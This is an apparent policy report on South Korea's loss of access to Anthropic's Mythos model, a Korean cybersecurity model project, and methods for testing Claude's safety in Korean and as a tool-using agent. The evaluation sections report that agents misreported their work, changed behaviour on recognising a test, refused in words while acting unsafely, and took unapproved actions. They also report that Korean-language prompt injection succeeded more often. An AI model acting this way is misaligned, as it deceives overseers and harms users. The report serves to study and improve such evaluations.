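Samsung and SK Hynix are major producers of the memory that AI processors need, so South Korea has something that American AI companies want. But both companies were Glasswing members and still lost access in June. A threat to withhold chips would be hard to believe, because it would hurt two of South Korea's largest exporters and invite retaliation against a country that is trying to buy tens of thousands of American processors. Lim's milder idea of using chips to earn trust is more practical. For instance, in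 wider talks on technology supply, negotiators could ask the US government for a standing approval for named Korean defenders, which Anthropic cannot grant.

### The Korean cybersecurity model

The ministry was also preparing to support a Korean alternative. It ran a competition for a foundation model specialised in cybersecurity and offered one consortium 256 of Nvidia's B200 processors for ten months. 최 (2026) explained in *LG CNS, '사이버보안 특화 AI' 도전장⋯SKT·네이버클라우드와 3파전?* that the aim was a model many Korean companies and public bodies could build on to find flaws and respond to attacks.

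In August LG was preparing its own bid against SK Telecom and Naver Cloud, but LG companies later joined Naver's consortium. On 3 September the ministry chose that consortium over SK Telecom's, citing the breadth of its partnerships, its technology and its strategy. According to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud consortium to develop sovereign AI model for cybersecurity* (2026), it has 32 members, including the Financial Security Institute and Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power. The win brought Naver Cloud back into the state's AI programme after it was eliminated from the general national model competition in January.

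The government is supplying about 6% of the processors. Naver Cloud is contributing 4,000 B200s, and LG is contributing 256 older H200s. *2000억 투입한 네이버, '보파모'로 사업보국 실현* (장, 2026) values Naver's contribution at roughly 200 billion won (about $150 million). The ministry is therefore getting a much larger project than it is paying for, but it depends on Naver remaining willing to commit processors that could earn money elsewhere.

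#### What the consortium is building

The consortium plans to develop Naver's HyperCLOVA X into a model for defence and LG's Exaone into one that simulates attacks, each with about 700 billion parameters. In 서 (2026), *LG CNS "보안 특화 AI, 글로벌 모델 100% 성능 목표"*, Jeon Eun-sook, who runs LG CNS's security business, says that when one model misses an attack that the other finds, the developers will train the model that missed it on that case. LG CNS plans to run the models in isolated environments and require a person to approve any high-risk action.

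Jeon says the goal is to match leading global models in security work. Jeon considers the quality of the training data the most important factor, and ten months is a short time to collect and clean it. The consortium has about 830 terabytes of data from its members, including operators of power and telecom networks, but staff must remove duplicates and personal information. LG CNS will use customers' data only with their consent.

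This data could give a Korean model an advantage over Mythos, since Anthropic presumably has few records of attacks on Korean power companies. The consortium also plans versions for networks with no internet connection. A Korean defence agency could run such a model itself, without sending anything to a supplier abroad.

The plan to release the models as open source is more troubling. Financial News' *NAVER Cloud Begins Developing Two 700B-Class Cybersecurity-Specialized AI Models* (2026) reports that the consortium will allow commercial use, which should help small Korean security companies build products. But Anthropic restricts Mythos because attackers could use it too, and anyone could download an open Korean model, including the one trained to simulate attacks. Releasing a model close to Mythos openly would be dangerous, while one that falls well short would be safer to release but a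 poor substitute. The ministry should require a safety evaluation of the attack model before release and keep the option of giving it only to vetted users.

#### Progress so far

Naver had begun training on its own 4,000 processors before the ministry announced the winner. On the day of the announcement, however, participating security companies said the consortium had not yet divided up the work (김, 2026, *보안 특화모델 참여 보안기업들 "역할 아직 분배 안해"*). The ministry planned to sign the contract later that month and hold an interim evaluation after five months, probably in early 2027. LG CNS hoped to give a first demonstration before the end of 2026. No test results appear to be public yet, so there is no good basis for judging how close the models are to Mythos.

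In 박 (2026), *K-시큐리티 살릴 보안 AI…'성능' 입증이 관건*, Kim Seung-joo, a professor at Korea University, argues that the government must decide whether the project is mainly meant to use Korean foundation models or to produce security AI that can compete with the world's best. A team that only wanted the best security tool might start from the strongest open model, wherever it came from, while this consortium starts from HyperCLOVA X and Exaone. The ministry has good reasons to want a Korean base, but it should admit that this may reduce performance.

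### Does the episode prove the need for sovereign AI?

After the order, Ha Jung-woo, who had recently been the president's senior secretary for AI, wrote that this is what happens to countries that depend on others' AI, and that South Korea needed abilities of its own alongside international cooperation. The European Union had obtained access to Mythos only earlier that month, after weeks of talks, and a spokesman also said the order underlined Europe's need for "technological sovereignty", according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic cuts access to AI models over US 'national security' order* (2026).

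The cut-off shows that a foreign government can end South Korea's access to a model in an evening, over a dispute that does not involve Seoul. Switching to another American supplier would not remove that danger. DW reported that the US government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

The damage in June was small, however. The Korean Glasswing members had barely started, Anthropic's other models kept working, and Fable 5 returned in less than three weeks. The delay afterwards was more serious, because defenders need to find flaws before their opponents do. From 26 June to at least 6 October, some American defenders could use Mythos 5 or its successor while Korean ones apparently could not.

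A Korean model would have helped in those months only if it had been good enough. In November, Korean models still trailed the American leaders by a wide margin on general tests, and Lim had called it extremely difficult to replace the leading models through the national programme. A specialised model may do better within its field than general scores suggest. The cybersecurity project allows ten months, but Shin Jinwoo, a professor at the Korean science university KAIST, predicted in May that South Korea would be discussing its own Mythos-like model in two to three years if it concentrated investment on AI.

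Timing also complicates the case for building a Korean model. If Anthropic's forecast is right, several companies will have models like Mythos by mid-2027, around when the Korean project is due to finish. South Korea may then be able to choose among suppliers, and perhaps download a comparable open model, which would make its own model less distinctive. But attackers would have the same choice, so Korean defenders would more urgently need a model they can run whatever happens abroad.

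A Korean model would not be entirely independent either, because the consortium is training it on American processors, and Washington also controls exports of those. Anthropic could end Korean access to Mythos 5 within hours because the model runs on computers it controls. A new export order, by contrast, would not disable processors already installed in South Korea or a model stored on them, though it would make the next version harder to train.

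The episode therefore justifies a Korean model as a fallback for the most sensitive work, even one noticeably weaker than Mythos. It is not a reason to refuse Mythos in the meantime, because flaws found and repaired with an American model stay repaired if access is later lost. For the same reason, Korean organisations that get access should use it quickly on their most important systems, which the four members did not have time to do in June.

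### What a company cannot promise

An agreement with Anthropic cannot guarantee access to a model if the US government forbids it. Making the MOU legally binding would not change this, because Anthropic would still obey an American order and would probably have a defence against a claim for breach of contract. An agreement also cannot guarantee advance warning. Anthropic itself had none before a letter arrived on a Friday evening, and the letter did not explain the government's specific concern.

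Anthropic cannot promise equal treatment with American organisations either, which regained Mythos 5 first and were the first to get Mythos 5.1. Its Seoul office may also be less useful in such a crisis, since the June order covered the company's foreign employees. Under that order, a Korean engineer at Anthropic could not have used Mythos 5 to help KISA with a problem.

There is still a good deal that the ministry can ask for. Anthropic could agree to do the following if an order stops Korean access:

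- tell a named official within hours, to the extent the law allows
- hand over any findings about Korean systems that it has already produced and may lawfully share
- apply to the US government for permission to restore access for Korean defenders
- keep an unrestricted model ready as a substitute, with help in moving to it

These promises would have been useful in June. The ministry spent the weekend after the order trying to establish the facts, and on 1 July it was still waiting to hear about KISA's access. The two sides signed the MOU during the suspension, but its known terms include none of these promises.

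Only the US government can offer more than that. South Korea could ask it to exempt named public bodies and critical companies from new controls, or at least to give advance notice before applying them to an ally. Washington could still break such a commitment, but Korean diplomats could then raise the breach with it directly. In June they had no such commitment to invoke, and Anthropic and American officials held the talks that decided when Korean users would regain access to Fable 5.

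## Testing Claude in Korean and as an autonomous agent

Most Korean users will only ever use Claude's public models, not Mythos. Some use them as agents, as Naver's engineers do with Claude Code. The June MOU provides for the Korea AI Safety Institute to test Claude's safety in Korean and its behaviour as an agent. According to 김, the institute and Anthropic also plan to design the testing system together. That should make the tests better informed, but it also gives Anthropic a say in how the institute judges its models.

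A brief search of Korean websites and research papers in early December 2026 found no evaluation of Claude published by the institute since the MOU. The search may have missed one, or the institute may have shared its results only with Anthropic. The closest to one is *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), which came out in May, a month before the MOU. Researchers from the institute and the American company Scale AI tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic has released stronger models since, so most of the evidence on what to expect from Claude in Korean comes from older versions or other companies' models.

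### Why English results may not carry over

Developers can train on far more English text than Korean, so a model may recognise a harmful request in English but miss the same request in Korean slang. *KSAFE-MM* (2026), a Korean benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, attributes models' bias towards English to English-centred training.

Translation can also create a false gap between languages or hide a real one. The international network of AI safety institutes had this problem when it tested the same prompts in ten languages. An English prompt asked for help to "forge" handwriting, while the Malay version used a word meaning "copy". *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the milder word affected the answer. A comparison of the two answers would therefore partly reflect the translator's choice of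 verb.

Whether an answer is harmful can depend on local law. Canadian reviewers in the same exercise noticed that one copyright prompt involved T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, whose copyright had expired in Canada, so the prompt no longer tested what it was meant to test. On one of the Korean prompts, only one of the two models gave an answer that fitted Korean law.

Korean speakers also show their relationship to the listener through verb endings. *Building Korean linguistic resource for NLU data generation* (2026) lists six speech styles, two of which are falling out of use. A test written entirely in one polite style may miss how a model reacts to an order from someone who sounds like a boss. Koreans tend to avoid blunt rejection, so marking software that looks for the equivalent of "I can't help with that" may overlook a good refusal.

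Recognizing some harms requires knowledge of the country. A model may have learned to be careful about Groom Lake, a secretive American test site, but not about South Korea's Anheung test site. Translating an English prompt into Korean would not reveal this gap, because the prompt would still be about Groom Lake.

### Is Korean actually less safe?

The network's study suggests that it is, at least for some attacks. Vij and colleagues tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, with 699 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to override a model's instructions. Not every language had a full translation of the prompts. Human reviewers accepted an average of 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Other languages generally scored slightly below English, and all were within about 10 to 15% of it.

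The models did noticeably worse in Korean than in English on prompt injection, in which an attacker slips in instructions that conflict with the model's original ones. In 127 cases, the attack worked in only one of the two languages, Korean in 98 and English in 29. Chance would hardly ever produce such a lopsided split. But the main results come from a single run, both models are now old, and the models did worse on privacy in English than in the other languages.

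Lee and colleagues found the opposite with newer models. Across the models, the Korean versions of their tasks drew less harmful answers than the English ones. Their benchmark has 1,235 tasks on weapons, political violence, crime and leaks of sensitive information. Of these, 565 contain no local references and appear in both English and Korean. The other 670 come in four versions, pairing each language with both an American and a Korean setting to separate the effect of the language from the effect of the subject.

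Part of that result may come from the tricks in the prompts. Many present the harmful request through role-play, disguise or an emotional appeal. When Lee and colleagues removed these tricks, the Korean advantage became small for closed models and reversed for open ones. Tricks devised in English may work less well after translation.

Other Korean research suggests greater danger. Lee and colleagues cite CAGE, which adapted prompts to Korean culture and found that they succeeded more often than direct translations, and *KSAFE-MM*, which also found that local content made attacks more successful. Those prompts covered a wider range of social harms, and some included images.

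Claude is a closed model, so the most reasonable guess is that a plainly harmful chat request is about as likely to fail in Korean as in English, or slightly more likely. There is much less basis for guessing about requests that draw on Korean culture, and almost none for guessing about Claude working as an agent in Korean.

### Running an evaluation

#### Choosing the risks

The testers need to decide which harms matter in South Korea before they look at any answers. Sensible candidates include phone fraud in Korean, leaks of resident registration numbers and questions about military sites. *AssurAI* (2025), a dataset of Korean social and cultural risks, is another starting point. The set should also include harmless requests on similar subjects, such as a nurse asking about a dangerous drug dose. Otherwise a model that refuses everything would look perfectly safe, even though it gave the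 nurse no help.

#### Writing the prompts

Korean speakers should write many of the prompts from scratch. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how SK Telecom did this for its own model. The company's staff wrote 224 hostile prompts, 78% of which were conversations where the user worked towards a harmful goal over several exchanges. The median conversation had six messages and the longest had 78. A test of single questions would miss this kind of gradual persuasion.

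However, testers need matched pairs of Korean and English prompts to tell whether Claude is less safe in Korean than in English. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, translators replaced American names with comparable Korean ones, then translated the result back into English to check that the prompts had kept their harmful aim. A good evaluation would include both matched pairs and prompts written only in Korean, and report the results separately.

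The testers also have to record the model's settings, because a result for Claude with extended reasoning off may not apply when it is on. SK Telecom's model became easier to attack when it reasoned at length before answering, but this did not hold for every model in the comparison.

#### Setting the marking rules

In the network's study, four Korean reviewers often disagreed about whether an answer was harmful, and one changed their mind when they saw the same answer again. The Korea AI Safety Institute suggested using several grades instead of only acceptable and unacceptable.

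More specific questions may work better. In a later test with Singapore, the Korean institute used narrow factual criteria, such as whether an email contained a particular kind of password. People and the automated marker agreed on well over 90% of the criteria. The tasks were different, so the wording of the questions may not fully explain the higher agreement, but other tests could easily adopt more specific questions.

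#### Checking the automated marking

A large test produces too many answers for people to read, so testers usually have a second AI model grade them. In the network's study, that model and human reviewers disagreed on 6.7% of Korean answers. Across the languages tested, they disagreed most often about answers that began with a warning but then gave harmful help, because the model often accepted the warning and missed the help.

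The marker's verdict can depend on the language of its own instructions. In one example from *KSAFE-MM*, a marker called an answer about manipulating photographs unsafe when its instructions were in English, but safe when they were in Korean. The developers chose English because the Korean instructions led to oversimplified judgements, but they accepted that the marker would then miss some nuances of the Korean prompts.

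Ordinary software can handle the parts of marking that follow fixed rules. *LoCar* (2026), a study of Korean-speaking assistants in cars, added a simple check of verb endings to an AI system that marked politeness, and average agreement with human judges rose from 0.69 to 0.94. Native speakers should still check a random sample and every borderline case, without first seeing the automated marks. The network adopted this practice of hiding the marks for its next exercise, after participants in the first had been able to see them.

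#### Reporting the result

*Redefining Evaluation Standards* (2025) found that Korean evaluations of language models were inconsistent across institutions. The institute should therefore publish its settings, marking rules and number of runs with the score, so that others can repeat the test. It should also report how uncertain the score is, which depends heavily on the number of prompts.

### How many prompts are enough?

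Suppose the institute gives Claude 200 harmful prompts in English and a separate set of 200 in Korean, and finds 6 unsafe answers in English and 12 in Korean. A press officer could easily turn this result into a headline saying that Claude is twice as dangerous in Korean.

The unsafe rates are 3% and 6%, a gap of 3 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance between samples, is

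√(0.03 × 0.97 ÷ 200 + 0.06 × 0.94 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.021

or about 2.1 percentage points. Multiplying the unrounded figure by 1.96 gives a margin of about 4 points on either side. The 95% interval therefore runs from about −1 to +7. If the testers repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true gap. This one includes zero, so the test does not settle whether Korean is less safe, equally safe or even slightly safer.

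With 2,000 prompts in each language and the same unsafe rates, the interval for the gap narrows to about 1.7 to 4.3 points. The institute could then reasonably say that Claude gave more unsafe answers to the Korean set. It would need roughly 750 prompts per language to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true gap of this size.

| Invented example | English unsafe | Korean unsafe | Gap | 95% interval |
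|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 prompts per language | 6 | 12 | 3 points | about −1 to +7 |
| 2,000 prompts per language | 60 | 120 | 3 points | about 1.7 to 4.3 |

The interval accounts only for chance in the choice of prompts, and marking errors can matter just as much. At the network's 6.7% disagreement rate, people and the automated marker would differ on about 13 of 200 Korean answers, more than the 12 marked unsafe in the example. Running the same 200 prompts ten times is also not equivalent to testing 2,000 different prompts, because every run repeats the same translation errors.

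Testers can narrow the interval with fewer requests by giving the model matched versions of each request in both languages. They can then focus on the requests where the two results differ, because differences in difficulty between requests largely cancel out.

### What an agent adds

When a chatbot gives a bad answer, a person still decides what to do with it, whereas an agent may already have acted on its mistake, for example by sending an email. Testers therefore have to read the record of every step the agent took and every tool it used, as well as its final message, because the message may not match the record.

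*Same Intent, Different Actions* (Kim, 2026) shows how large the difference can be. Kim, a researcher at the Korea AI Safety Institute, took 52 pairs of harmful and harmless tasks and wrote each task in six Korean forms, including an honorific form, an urgent one and one that invoked authority. This produced 624 prompts. Kim ran each prompt three times on each of three sizes of Qwen3, a Chinese open-weight model.

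When the models had no tools, Kim detected no unsafe answers. When they had tools, the average rate of unsafe actions across the six forms was 2.0% for the smallest model, 4.8% for the middle one and 6.1% for the largest. Sometimes an agent refused in words but carried out unsafe steps anyway, so a test that checked only its reply would have passed it.

Urgent requests produced the highest rate of unsafe actions in all three models, reaching 15.4% in the largest model, compared with 5.1% for neutral wording. These results do not prove that urgency is a weakness. In a follow-up that removed explicit instructions to skip checks, the differences were not statistically significant. The agents handling harmful tasks also received a label naming the form of the request, so the wording may not have caused the whole effect.

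The clearer lesson is that testing with one form of wording is not enough. In that follow-up, one form exposed unsafe actions by the largest model in 12 of 52 tasks, and three others exposed nine more. Wording also affected how often harmless tasks were completed. The smallest model completed 11.5% of them after a neutral request, but 94.2% when the user offered to take responsibility.

### The joint tests of agents

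#### The network's test

South Korea took part in a larger exercise with institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya and Britain. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led a separate part on cybersecurity. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 fraud and leakage tasks in each of nine languages, which the testers gave to two unnamed agents with simulated tools.

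Some tasks were openly malicious. In others, a harmless request led the agent to a file or web page containing hidden malicious instructions. A third group was harmless but easy to handle badly, such as a request to send information to one of two people with the same name. An agent passed if it refused the malicious tasks and completed the harmless ones safely.

In the Korean institute's analysis, the stronger agent passed 59.53% of the English tasks and 39.51% of the Korean ones. The weaker agent passed 23.98% in English and 20.39% in Korean. Neither agent refused the hidden instructions in Korean. In some runs, the agent ended by warning against an action it had already carried out.

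The institute also compared 239 matched pairs of results. Both versions passed in 62 pairs, both failed in 118, only the English version passed in 50, and only the Korean version passed in 9. The pass rate was about 17 percentage points lower in Korean, with a 95% interval of about 11 to 23 points if the pairs are independent. Unlike the gap in the invented example, this one is too large to attribute to chance.

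Not all of it reflects weaker safeguards, though. Agents could fail a harmless task for technical reasons, and translating the tools sometimes left names in a task that no longer matched those in the software. The institute therefore recommended reporting refusals separately. Its automated markers also disagreed with people about leaks in 24.75% and 28.48% of the Korean cases. The testers ran each combination of language and agent only once, and they saw their main purpose as improving the methods rather than producing scores.

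#### The test with Singapore

The Korean and Singaporean institutes then built a more realistic test. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) tested three unnamed models on 12 ordinary office and customer-service tasks, with no attacker involved. Each institute built its own version of the simulated workplace and ran every task ten times per model, for 720 runs in total. Another AI model played the user.

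Each task had separate criteria for doing the job correctly and for protecting information. In one task, an agent had to tell a pushy customer about a late laptop without revealing the supplier. In Singapore's runs, two of the three models completed this task correctly every time but never met all the criteria for protecting information.

The table shows how often each model did everything correctly and safely.

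| Model | Singapore's tasks, Singapore's system | Singapore's tasks, Korea's system | Korea's tasks, Singapore's system | Korea's tasks, Korea's system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16.7% | 15.0% | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| B | 58.3% | 35.0% | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| C | 23.3% | 26.7% | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Model B scored 23 points lower on Singapore's tasks when the Korean institute ran them, almost entirely because it was less able to finish the work. Its safety results barely differed, with fully safe behavior in 100% of runs on one system and 98.3% on the other. Either institute alone could therefore have published a rather misleading overall score.

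The records of individual runs show how agents failed, which a score alone does not. While handling a refund, one agent correctly decided that the customer must not see an internal risk rating, but it included the rating in a message to the customer and then reported that it had not. Another clicked a payment button without checking the next page, said the flight booking had gone through and added two flights to the user's calendar. A few agents recognised the test environment and changed their behaviour, which is a good reason to make simulated workplaces convincing.

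An agent can also appear safe because it did too little to encounter the risk. One agent read only the titles of some software reports, so it never saw the secrets inside them. The automated marker labelled this protective, but a human reviewer said the run hadn't tested whether the agent could keep the secrets. The institutes excluded such untested criteria from the safety score and reported how often they occurred, up to 19.1% for one model. Human reviewers checked a tenth of the runs and agreed with the marker on 99.3% of the criteria in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in the Korean ones.

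The published conversations are in English, so this test is better evidence about agents than about Korean. Kim's test is stronger on Korean, which it varies carefully, but its simulated tools are simpler. The institute could combine the two to test Claude in a setting close to a Korean office.

### Which version of Claude to test

The simplest choice is to test the public product. The institute can buy access like any customer, and its results apply to what Koreans use. But the institute would find problems only after release. Testers may also be unable to tell whether the model itself refused a request or a separate filter blocked it.

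Testing an early version gives Anthropic time to fix faults before release. The institute would have to keep the results confidential for a while, and it should repeat the main tests on the released version, since Anthropic may have changed the model in between. Singapore has no such priority access, and the disclosed details of the Korean MOU don't include it.

A version with fewer safeguards is the right one for testing what the underlying model can do if someone gets past its protections, such as how much it could help a skilled attacker. It is a poor guide to what an ordinary user will experience, and anyone who stole it would have a more dangerous tool than the public version.

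Britain's AI Security Institute has had access to much more than the public product. It had tested Mythos Preview by mid-April 2026, according to gentic.news' *Claude Mythos Preview First to Pass AISI Cyber Evaluation* (2026). In a British cyber test made public in August, testers removed safeguards from Claude models and used deliberately permissive conditions unlike those of any Anthropic product. The agents took actions that the testers had not approved, so any institute seeking similar access needs to run its tests on tightly isolated computers.

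KISA's brief participation in Project Glasswing was not equivalent, because its purpose was to find flaws in software rather than to examine the model. The Korean institute would do better to start by testing the public models in Korean, which it can do with little help, and then ask to test early versions. In return, it can offer Korean reviewers, knowledge of local risks and experience of several joint tests, which Anthropic would find hard to get from London. It can wait to request a version without safeguards until it has a specific question that needs one.

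### Who may publish the results

Anthropic gave METR, an independent evaluator, non-public material to review the company's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research, and allowed METR to publish criticism. In *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR wrote that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that conclusion.

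This is a useful precedent for Seoul, though METR's terms do not bind Anthropic in its dealings with the Korean institute. The ministry should ask for at least as much freedom, including the right to name the exact version of Claude. The joint tests concealed which model produced which result. That was acceptable in an exercise about methods, and it probably made cooperation easier, but a hospital choosing an agent needs to know which model a warning about "Model C" refers to. Hiding the name would also be pointless in tests under an agreement with a single company.

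The case for withholding some of the prompts is stronger. Publishing all of them would let developers train their models to pass the test, and some contain details that could help criminals. The institute could release examples and its marking rules, keep the other prompts for future tests, and let another institute inspect them. It should also state which parts of the test Anthropic helped to design and commit, before it knows the result, to publishing it.

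## Checking what the cooperation has delivered

By early December 2026, nearly six months after the MOU was signed, Anthropic's Korean business had grown considerably. That growth would have given a minister plenty of successes to cite, mostly sales. The ministry had signed the MOU to get safety tests and security information, so a fair check has to look for those separately.

### A method

The check has four steps:

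1. **List the promises.** The text of the MOU is unpublished, so the list has to come from what the ministry and Anthropic said about it. If only one side mentioned an item, as with public-sector use, note that.
2. **Decide what evidence would count.** For tests in Korean, it could be a report that gives scores for a named version of Claude.
3. **Look for it, and record where.** Otherwise a later reader cannot tell whether a blank means that a search found nothing or that there was no search.
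4. **Ask what caused it.** Credit the MOU with a result only if it came after 18 June and the two sides would probably not have produced it anyway. Company sales go in a separate list.

It is best to finish the second step before starting the third, because people who search first tend to accept whatever they find. For example, the Korean institute's joint test with Singapore could be mistaken for a result of the MOU, because it deals with a similar subject, data leaks by AI agents, and the institute published it the same week as the signing. But according to ZDNet Korea, the report went online on 15 June, three days before the signing. The report also does not name the models tested, so it would not be evidence about Claude even if it had come out after the signing.

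Credit is also hard to assign because the agreements with AI companies overlap. The ministry signed an MOU with Google DeepMind in April, and the institute is discussing test methods with the company. The institute's agreement with OpenAI provides for joint safety tests using the institute's Korean-language data. If the institute publishes a new Korean safety benchmark next year, all three companies could plausibly claim to have helped. Only a test result for Claude would clearly bear on the Anthropic agreement, and even then the institute might have bought access to the model and run the test alone.

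### The five promises

No promise in the table is marked "shown", which would mean that a result is public, or "partly shown", which would mean that someone involved has confirmed that a specific piece of work is under way.

| Promise | What would show it kept | Position in early December 2026 | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests in Korean | Scores for a named version of Claude | No published joint test found | Without public evidence |
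| Evaluation of AI agents | A report on Claude using tools, from after 18 June | No published joint test found | Without public evidence |
| Sharing threat information | A KISA warning that credits Anthropic, or a count of exchanges | No dedicated search | Undetermined |
| Finding flaws in finance | Repaired flaws that a bank or the Financial Security Institute confirms | No dedicated search; lawmakers discussed hacking of financial firms in October | Undetermined |
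| Public-sector use (in Anthropic's account only) | A named public body using Claude under the MOU | No dedicated search; Samsung SDS plans to sell to the public sector | Undetermined |

Three searches for joint tests found none. No comparable search covered the other three promises, or dealings between the ministry and Anthropic in November and December, so published results may well exist on those. A reader who needs an answer on finance should ask the Financial Security Institute before drawing conclusions from this table.

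### What silence means

The institute published very little even before the MOU, so the missing test results don't necessarily reflect badly on the cooperation. In May it released a list of 42 Korean and foreign models that it had tested between January 2025 and April 2026. The list said what the models were tested for but gave no scores. The main exception ZDNet Korea mentions is Kakao's Kanana model, which the institute had tested with a Korean telecoms standards body. People in the industry suspected that the institute did not want to reveal how far Korean models were behind foreign ones.

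This record affects how much a reader can infer from finding no published result. Suppose the reader initially sees a 50% chance that the institute has finished a test of Claude with Anthropic. If the institute publishes only about one test in 42, finding no result should lower that estimate to about 49%, compared with about 9% if it published nine tests in ten.

The true figure is probably in between by now. In June the institute's head, Kim Myung-joo, said it planned to publish as much as possible of its future evaluations unless the company refused, though it might hide some models' names on request. If Kim has kept to that, the lack of published results since June is more informative than it would have been a year ago. The tests may not have started, they may be unfinished, or Anthropic may have objected to publication. The ministry could say which of these is true without releasing any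 scores.

The institute seems to have the means to test models. When the Electronic Times visited its offices in Seongnam, south of Seoul, staff demonstrated an evaluation platform. According to 정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ③ AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니*, the platform tests recent Korean and foreign models for risks to cybersecurity and national security, and for what agents do on their own.

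Confidentiality is also a weak excuse for withholding test results. On 23 October Britain's AI Security Institute published a report with embarrassing findings about an Anthropic model. According to 김, there was an attempted cyberattack on a real software developer during testing, and in later experiments the model did not always act on its own judgement that an attack was dangerous. A week earlier Anthropic had announced that it was giving six METR researchers the same access as its staff. 김 reported that they could publish their findings, including unfavourable ones, without the company's approval. It would be hard for Anthropic to justify stricter secrecy for a test of whether Claude is polite and safe in Korean.

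Threat information may be shared without any public record. If Anthropic told KISA that a criminal group was using AI to attack a Korean bank, publishing the warning could tip off the group. Months of public silence would therefore be consistent with either a useful exchange or no exchange at all, so "undetermined" would be a fair mark even after a long search.

The two sides could publish some figures without helping an attacker:

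- how many warnings Anthropic sent in the past year
- the typical delay between Anthropic learning of a threat and KISA receiving the warning
- how many organisations acted on a warning

The last of these matters most, because a warning can reach the right company and still do no good. After KISA told the telecom company LG Uplus about signs of a break-in, the company reportedly reinstalled the operating system on the servers concerned, which raised suspicions that it was hiding the incident.

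Evidence about software flaws may be easier to find. The web page of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests the company's models for dangerous abilities, links to a dashboard on coordinated disclosure that someone could search for Korean products. But a Korean entry would show only that Anthropic had reported a flaw, not that the cooperation led to the report, because the company was already reporting flaws to software makers around the world before it signed anything in Seoul.

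### What lawmakers asked in October

Each autumn the committees of the National Assembly question the ministries they oversee. The science and ICT committee questioned Bae on 6 and 23 October. These hearings were the best public opportunity so far to ask what the MOU had produced.

Much of the first day was about hacking. Choi Hyung-du, an opposition lawmaker, argued that hacks of financial firms were the science ministry's responsibility as well as the financial regulators'. Seo Cheon-ho, another opposition lawmaker, complained that each agency had its own response system and that no body covered the whole government. Bae promised that the ministry would take the lead. Since 1 October, an amended law had also allowed the government to inspect a company on signs of hacking, without waiting for the company to report an incident.

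The exchange most relevant to the MOU was about funds for a centre to manage software flaws, which the ministry had requested but the government left out of its budget proposal. Bae blamed tight finances and promised to seek the money with the Assembly's help, according to 안 and 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 독파모 공방에 정부 "사업 계속"⋯해킹 사태에는 "과기정통부가 대응 주도"(종합)*. This is a weakness on the Korean side. The June agreement may help to find flaws in banks' systems, but someone still has to check each flaw, decide which are urgent and make sure the owners fix them. Without a budget for that work, banks could be little safer even if Anthropic does everything it agreed to do.

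안 and 서's long account of the day does not mention the MOU. Anthropic did come up, however. Bae called Amodei's warnings about the dangers of AI self-contradictory in answer to a question from Kim Woo-young of the ruling Democratic Party, as 이 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈, 아모데이 AI 위험 경고에 "이율배반적"*, reported. The remark was surprisingly sharp, given that Bae's department had signed a safety agreement with Amodei's company. But ministers criticise partners for many reasons, and the remark is not evidence that the joint work has stalled.

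On 23 October the frontier AI project, the larger of the two state programmes for Korean models, came up both morning and afternoon. Bae described it as a strategic asset the country must have (이 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 종일 프런티어AI 공방…배경훈 "국가적인 전략자산 차원, 반드시 확보"*). Park Jeong-ha, an opposition lawmaker, said it would cost 16 trillion won (roughly $12 billion), with 11 trillion coming from private investors, and worried that one company would get a privileged position. The project's size probably explains why it attracted more questions than the MOU, which had no announced budget.

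At that hearing, Park asked for the first draft of the project's budget. Bae replied that the finance authorities objected to handing it over, but that Park's office could inspect it. 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"* also reports Bae's admission that only some of the meetings about the project had minutes. Committee members could ask to inspect the MOU and a log of exchanges with Anthropic in the same way. They would then know whether confidential work was happening, and the details would stay confidential. They should ask soon, while the officials involved still remember the meetings that have no minutes.

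News reports are an incomplete record of the two days, so the committee's minutes or the ministry's written answers could contain something on the MOU that reporters left out.

### President Lee's meeting with Amodei

On 24 July President Lee Jae-myung met Amodei in San Francisco, the first stop on a trip to the United States and Latin America. Lee said that South Korea was about to invest heavily in AI and asked Anthropic for its "special interest", investment and contribution. According to the president's spokesperson, Kang Yu-jung, Lee also proposed South Korea as the main base for Anthropic's AI infrastructure in Asia. He argued that Anthropic's models, as Mythos had shown, would go well with Korean chips and data centres and a large domestic market.

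Amodei was warm but much less specific. Financial News quotes him as saying that Korean memory makers had invested a lot in Anthropic and that the company planned to work with them on data centres and in other areas. This could be a promise to build in South Korea, or it could equally mean buying Korean memory for data centres in Texas. The newspaper's account of the meeting contains no sum, site or date.

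It is still unclear whether any investment or data centre followed the talks. A contract for electricity, a building permit or a filing by a Korean partner would be convincing evidence, but a second announcement of the same intention would add little.

According to Financial News, Amodei also said that Anthropic had signed "many" MOUs with the science ministry, and that these had led to tests in AI security and the cyber field. Only the June agreement is public, so "many" was probably politeness or a slip in translation. The Korean wording also leaves it unclear whether the tests had begun or had only been arranged. His remark is the closest thing to public confirmation that work under the MOU was under way, but it is too vague for a mark of "partly shown". The ministry can now ask Anthropic which tests he meant.

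### The offer to Korean researchers

People who follow government technology deals often count announcements as results, partly because announcements are much easier to find. Anthropic's June offer of Claude access for up to 60 researchers at the National AI Research Lab is a good test of this habit.

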